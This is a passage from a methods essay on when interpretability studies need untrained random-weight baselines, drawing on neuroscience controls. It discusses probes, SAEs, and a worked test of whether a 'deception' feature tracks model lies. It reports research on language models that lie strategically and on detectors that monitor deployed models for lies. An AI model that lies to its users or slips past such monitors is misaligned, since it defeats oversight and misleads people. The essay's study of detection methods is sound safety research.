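Encoding models have the same problem when a regression fits thousands of weights to a wide random layer. Restricting the fitted part often helps in both interpretability and brain prediction. Linear probes tend to be more selective than nonlinear ones, and linear alignment maps follow the model's ability more closely than nonlinear maps do. Limiting the regression similarly makes it easier to distinguish trained vision models from random ones.

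Testing whether the activity affects the network's output also helps distinguish trained networks from random ones, but only if the fitted part can't produce the effect alone. Bricken and colleagues used the model's own output weights to check explanations based on its inputs, and the random model scored at chance. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps directly on the desired outputs, and random models passed the test.

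Testing on new material can show that a map has learned the answers. Sutter and colleagues found that IIA was low when they tested on names that had not been used for fitting. The near-perfect scores had come from tests that reused the fitting names in new sentences. Splitting the data by name serves the same purpose as keeping each passage entirely on one side of the split in a brain study.

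## When to require an untrained baseline for AI systems

Random networks do well on so many interpretability tests that researchers could require an untrained baseline for every claim about what happens inside an AI system. Neuroscientists have good reasons to use this control. Some of those reasons are weaker for AI researchers, who have much better data, but AI models also introduce their own confounds.

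### How models differ from brains as objects of study

In a brain study, researchers compare the trained and untrained networks with the same brain recordings. When they study an AI system, the untrained network replaces the system itself, so the recordings of its activity change too. This is possible because researchers can recover a model's starting weights or draw new ones, whereas they can't return an adult's brain to its state before learning.

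AI researchers can also measure their networks almost perfectly. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, points out that researchers can record every unit under any condition, manipulate any unit, and repeat the recordings at different stages of training. Most networks have no internal noise, so the same input always produces the same activity. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) adds that many laboratories can study the same model, whereas every animal has different neurons and researchers soon lose access to the ones they recorded.

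Noise is less likely to explain a tie between trained and untrained networks when the system being studied is an AI rather than a brain. AI researchers can measure a network's activity with a reliability of 1 and run millions of inputs, whereas a real gap in noisy brain data can take thousands of images to detect. Neuroscientists can also attribute a puzzling result to an unrecorded brain region or a change in the animal's state, but Lindsay notes that a fully observed network has no such outside factors. Labelled examples can still be scarce. A study of lying, for example, may have only a few hundred transcripts of lies.

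When data are abundant, researchers can easily mistake a statistically significant difference for an important one. With a million independent inputs, a gap of 0.003 between two correlations near 0.5 would be significant, though usually too small to matter. More inputs also can't make up for testing only one random network.

Researchers can intervene on a model far more freely than on a brain, but they still need controls, even with perfect access to the system. The Transmitter's *Trading places* warns that interventions can create localisation illusions, in which changing part of a network wrongly suggests that this part is responsible for a function.

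### Confounds that vary between models

Everyone in a language experiment hears or reads the same sentence, but two language models may receive it as different sequences of tokens. Suppose a probe predicts whether a city is famous. If a tokeniser keeps "Paris" whole and breaks "Ouagadougou" into five pieces, the number of pieces gives the probe a clue even in a random network. An untrained baseline has to match the trained model in this and several other properties:

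| Property | How it can affect a score | What the baseline should do |
|---|---|---|
| Tokeniser | Token counts partly reflect the length and rarity of words | Use the trained model's tokeniser |
| Position codes | Activity depends on where a token occurs | Use the same type of code, with positions balanced across categories |
| Embeddings | Learned word similarities pass through random layers | Test one version with trained embeddings and one with random ones |
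| Weight scale | It changes the size of the activity and how far random layers distort their input | Match the trained variance in one version and use the original starting weights in another |
| Normalisation statistics | Stored averages come from the training data | Test both default and recalibrated values |

If two models differ in these properties, each needs its own baseline. Suppose model A scores 0.70 and model B scores 0.60, while their untrained versions score 0.55 and 0.40. Model A has the higher score, but training added 0.15 to A and 0.20 to B.

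### The case for a general requirement

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond to the task. Røislien's *Statistics lessons from a salmon* describes three significant dots in the image. The researchers concluded that they had either discovered that a dead fish could think or had a problem with their uncorrected statistics. They had tested many voxels without allowing for the number of tests. With 100,000 voxels and a threshold of 1 in 1,000, for example, noise alone would produce about 100 significant results.

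*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dead salmon" for convincing explanations of networks that have only random weights. The analogy is imperfect because the salmon's signals were noise, which a correction for multiple tests removes. A random network's activity does depend on its input, so a probe's success can survive any such correction.

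Méloux and colleagues trace the problem to a deeper cause, which is that the data often fit several incompatible explanations equally well. They propose treating an explanation as a parameter that researchers estimate from a network's activity, as a statistician estimates a slope. A researcher first specifies a distribution μ of questions about the network, a set of candidate explanations, and a measure *D* of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation *e* is then

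$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ \text{answer predicted by } e)\big]$$

For a linear probe, the candidates are linear maps and *D* is the classification error. For a causal alignment map, the questions are interchange interventions, and interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − *L*. The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest error.

In one small example, a network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. One explanation includes only A, another only B, and a third both. If a researcher tests each explanation by setting the units it leaves out to 0, the output is always correct, so all three have zero error. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 rules out the explanation that includes only B, because it predicts 0 but the network outputs 1. Setting B to 1 likewise rules out the explanation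 that includes only A.

An untrained baseline wouldn't have settled that example, and Méloux and colleagues regard it as only a minimum requirement. Their test applies the same method to *B* randomised networks and counts how many score at least as well as the real one:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random scores} \geq \text{observed score}\}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just enough for the usual 5% level.

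They tried the test on three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks. In the first, probes judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Probes on every layer of BERT did much better than chance, but at no layer were they significantly better than probes on the random networks. However, BERT's advantage grew in later layers, and a non-significant result on 1,000 sentences doesn't show that the trained and random networks perform equally well.

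On the second task, labeling parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. Méloux and colleagues don't conclude that the other layers lack part-of-speech information. Much of that information is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers, so comparing a probe with guessing can't show what the trained layers add.

The third used Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random versions kept the trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variance. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically very clear by the final layers. Most of the geographical information a probe can read from this model seems to be in its embeddings. Because the random versions kept these embeddings,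 this baseline measures only what the later layers add.

Such tests often take little compute. Méloux and colleagues note that probing and similar methods don't require retraining the network, and that several controls take at most one extra run of the model. SAEs take more compute to test because each random network needs its own SAE.

Some researchers may prefer to wait for better methods that don't produce such errors. Méloux and colleagues reply that many improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's capacity, are themselves statistical remedies that the field introduced one method at a time. Under a general requirement, researchers would apply them more consistently.

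### The case against

A network with random layers can perform computations. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the random middle layers of small transformers and trained only the input embeddings and the output layer. With 1,024 units per layer, these networks reached 100% accuracy on four tasks, including adding ten-digit numbers and finding the value that followed a given marker in a list. Some of their attention patterns resembled those of fully trained models. An analyst who found an algorithm in such a network could be right, so it would be too strict to dismiss every method that finds structure in random layers.

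However, these networks were partly trained. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the output layer, accuracy fell to 18% on the marker task and 27% on addition. Random layers also did badly at memorising arbitrary associations: in a smaller model, they stored about 5%, compared with 81% after full training.

Another objection is that randomising weights may leave much of a model's behaviour intact. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) randomised individual layers of ResNet-34, an image network with skip connections. Its category scores remained correlated with the originals because the skip connections carried the signal past the randomised layer. A faithful saliency map should then stay similar too, but the usual test would penalise this similarity. A map of pure noise gets an excellent result because it has nothing in common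 with the original map.

Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation, which does badly on randomisation tests, outperformed three gradient methods at identifying the image regions that affected the model's output. They measured this by replacing regions with blurred copies. Skip connections are mainly a problem for partial randomisation, but noise affects any test that gives a map a better score merely for changing.

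Some measures, such as loss recovered, have no useful meaning for a random network. The same can be true of measures of behaviour. For example, a researcher can't find which feature makes an untrained model refuse harmful requests, because an untrained model can't understand or refuse requests.

Passing a null test is also weak evidence for any claim beyond beating the null. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two Pythia models and labelled each feature with the next token that was most overrepresented when the feature was active. The test accepted a feature if this token was more than four times as common as usual. It rejected all 16 artificial null features, which included random directions and scrambled versions of real features.

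The study then removed each of the most strongly associated features and measured whether the model became worse specifically at predicting that feature's token. This happened for 45% of the features it could evaluate and 0.5% of control features with similar activity, a difference with a 95% interval of 29 to 58 percentage points. The labels were therefore informative, but more than half lacked causal support. Some of those features may still matter, because other parts of a model can compensate for a missing one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly describes randomisation tests for saliency maps as necessary but not sufficient.

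Finally, a detector can be useful regardless of where its features come from. A company that monitors a deployed model for lies mainly needs to know how many lies the detector catches and how often it raises a false alarm. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) evaluates deception detectors by their performance across several datasets. It found that on Gemma-2-27B, SAE features gave no clear improvement over the model's ordinary activity. That comparison can guide the choice of detector without an untrained network.

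An untrained baseline could still reveal a weakness in the detector. If the detector is just as accurate with a random network, it may depend on telltale words in the transcript. A simple text classifier might then do the same job with less computation, and both could fail if the model lies in different words. Méloux and colleagues also warn that a test of practical usefulness can mislead if it has no null comparison or estimate of uncertainty.

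The objections are good reasons not to require an untrained baseline for every study, but they are much weaker when a study claims that a model learned something, because that claim is about the effect of training. Exploratory work should also be exempt. Méloux and colleagues exclude it from their framework because its purpose is to generate hypotheses, which a later study can test.

### Matching the baseline to the claim

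Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, grade claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in a network's activity to an explanation of the computation. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, similarly separate information that a network represents from information that it uses. The table applies this idea to four common claims:

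| Claim | Baseline | Statistic | The claim lacks support if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The information is present | The same network with shuffled or control labels | Held-out accuracy minus accuracy with those labels | Both accuracies are about equal |
| Training produced it | The same architecture with random weights | Trained score minus average untrained score | The gap is too small to matter |
| The model uses it | Equally large changes to other features of the trained model | Effect on the relevant behaviour minus the effect of the control changes | The control changes have a similar effect |
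| Two models learned the same thing | Two untrained networks with the same architectures | Similarity of the trained pair minus that of the untrained pair | The untrained pair is at least as similar |

An untrained network is the right baseline for the second and fourth claims. It is too strict for the first, because information can be present without training. Parra makes the same distinction by calling random-weight models "a matched reference, not a permutation null". An untrained network is usually no help for the third claim, because it doesn't have the behaviour that the feature is supposed to influence.

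Evidence for one claim can't replace evidence for another. Hu and colleagues cite work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from many brain regions, but only some of those regions predicted how people categorised the object. Even a successful intervention may not show what a part does. In zebra finches, silencing one brain region disrupts singing immediately, but the birds recover after permanent damage to it. The immediate effect apparently comes from disturbing other circuits, so it doesn't show that the region is essential for song.

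For the fourth claim, a high similarity score also doesn't identify which direction in one model corresponds to which direction in the other. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* fitted a linear map between two models and then rotated it at random. The map became useless for predicting one model's activity from the other's, but CKA didn't change, because it depends only on the two sets of activity. A researcher who claims that a particular feature exists in both models should change it in one, transfer the change through the map, and check that the other model's output changes in the same way.

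### Testing the claim that a feature represents deception

Suppose an automatic system labels an SAE feature "deception", and a developer wants to use the feature to detect lies. The label alone is weak evidence that this will work. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) found that features with such labels were rarely active when models lied strategically, and that turning them up or down didn't stop the lies.

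To test whether training produced the feature, the developer collects lies and honest answers of similar length from the trained model in similar scenarios. An untrained network can't lie, so the developer runs the same transcripts through 20 re-randomised copies, which keep the trained embeddings and the scale of the trained weights. The developer trains a separate SAE on each copy. In every network, including the trained one, the developer picks the feature that best separates lies from honest answers in half of the scenarios and measures its AUROC in the other half. Choosing the trained model's feature by its label but searching for the best feature in the random networks would favour the random networks.

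The statistic is the trained network's AUROC minus the random networks' average. Suppose the trained network scores 0.83. If the random networks average 0.79 and three of them score at least 0.83, *p* is 4/21, or 0.19. This counts against the claim that the layers learned to represent deception, because the words in the transcripts and their embeddings can explain most of the score. If the random networks average 0.60 and none reaches 0.83, the gap is 0.23 and *p* is 0.048, which supports the claim. Another set of random networks, with the embeddings also randomized, would show how much the learned embeddings contribute.

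A large gap between the trained model and the untrained baseline could still come from a feature that represents deception as a topic. To check this, the developer measures the feature while the model honestly summarises stories about fraud. If the feature is as active then as during lies, it probably doesn't indicate that the model is lying. The untrained baseline can't detect this problem, because the model could also learn about the topic during training.

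To test whether the model uses the feature, the developer removes it in new scenarios and counts the lies, then does the same for control features with similar activity. Suppose the model lies in 50% of cases normally, 30% without the feature, and 48% without a control feature. The difference between removing the feature and removing the control is 18 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 9 to 27 if each rate comes from 200 independent runs. An interval close to zero would count against the claim that the model uses the feature, as would a fall in lies that comes from more broken answers rather than more honest ones. When *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) steered a model towards honesty, honest answers peaked at a moderate strength. Stronger steering reduced dishonesty further but produced more invalid results.

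That study also cautions that its labels describe behaviour, so the signals it found predict deceptive actions but aren't direct evidence of an intention to deceive. Likewise, if the feature passes every test, the developer can conclude that the model learned a feature that helps produce its lies in scenarios like these, but not that the model intends to deceive.

### What to report

A study that compares a trained model with an untrained baseline should report:

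- The number of trained networks and random seeds, and how much the scores vary between them. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) detected the effects of fine-tuning just as clearly with one random set of features as with a trained SAE. It concludes only that detection doesn't require the trained SAE, because one random draw can't show that every choice of features would work.
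- How the researchers chose the layer and the feature, whether they did so on separate data, and whether the baseline went through the same search.
- Which properties the random weights keep, including the embeddings and the mean and variance of each layer, and where any normalisation statistics came from.
- The gap between the trained and untrained scores with a 95% interval, and the smallest gap that the study could reliably detect. One test in the fine-tuning study could detect only effects of about 0.081 or more, roughly three times the 0.025 that fine-tuning had produced in another test, so finding nothing there was weak evidence of no effect. A claim that two scores are equal also needs a margin that the researchers set in advance.
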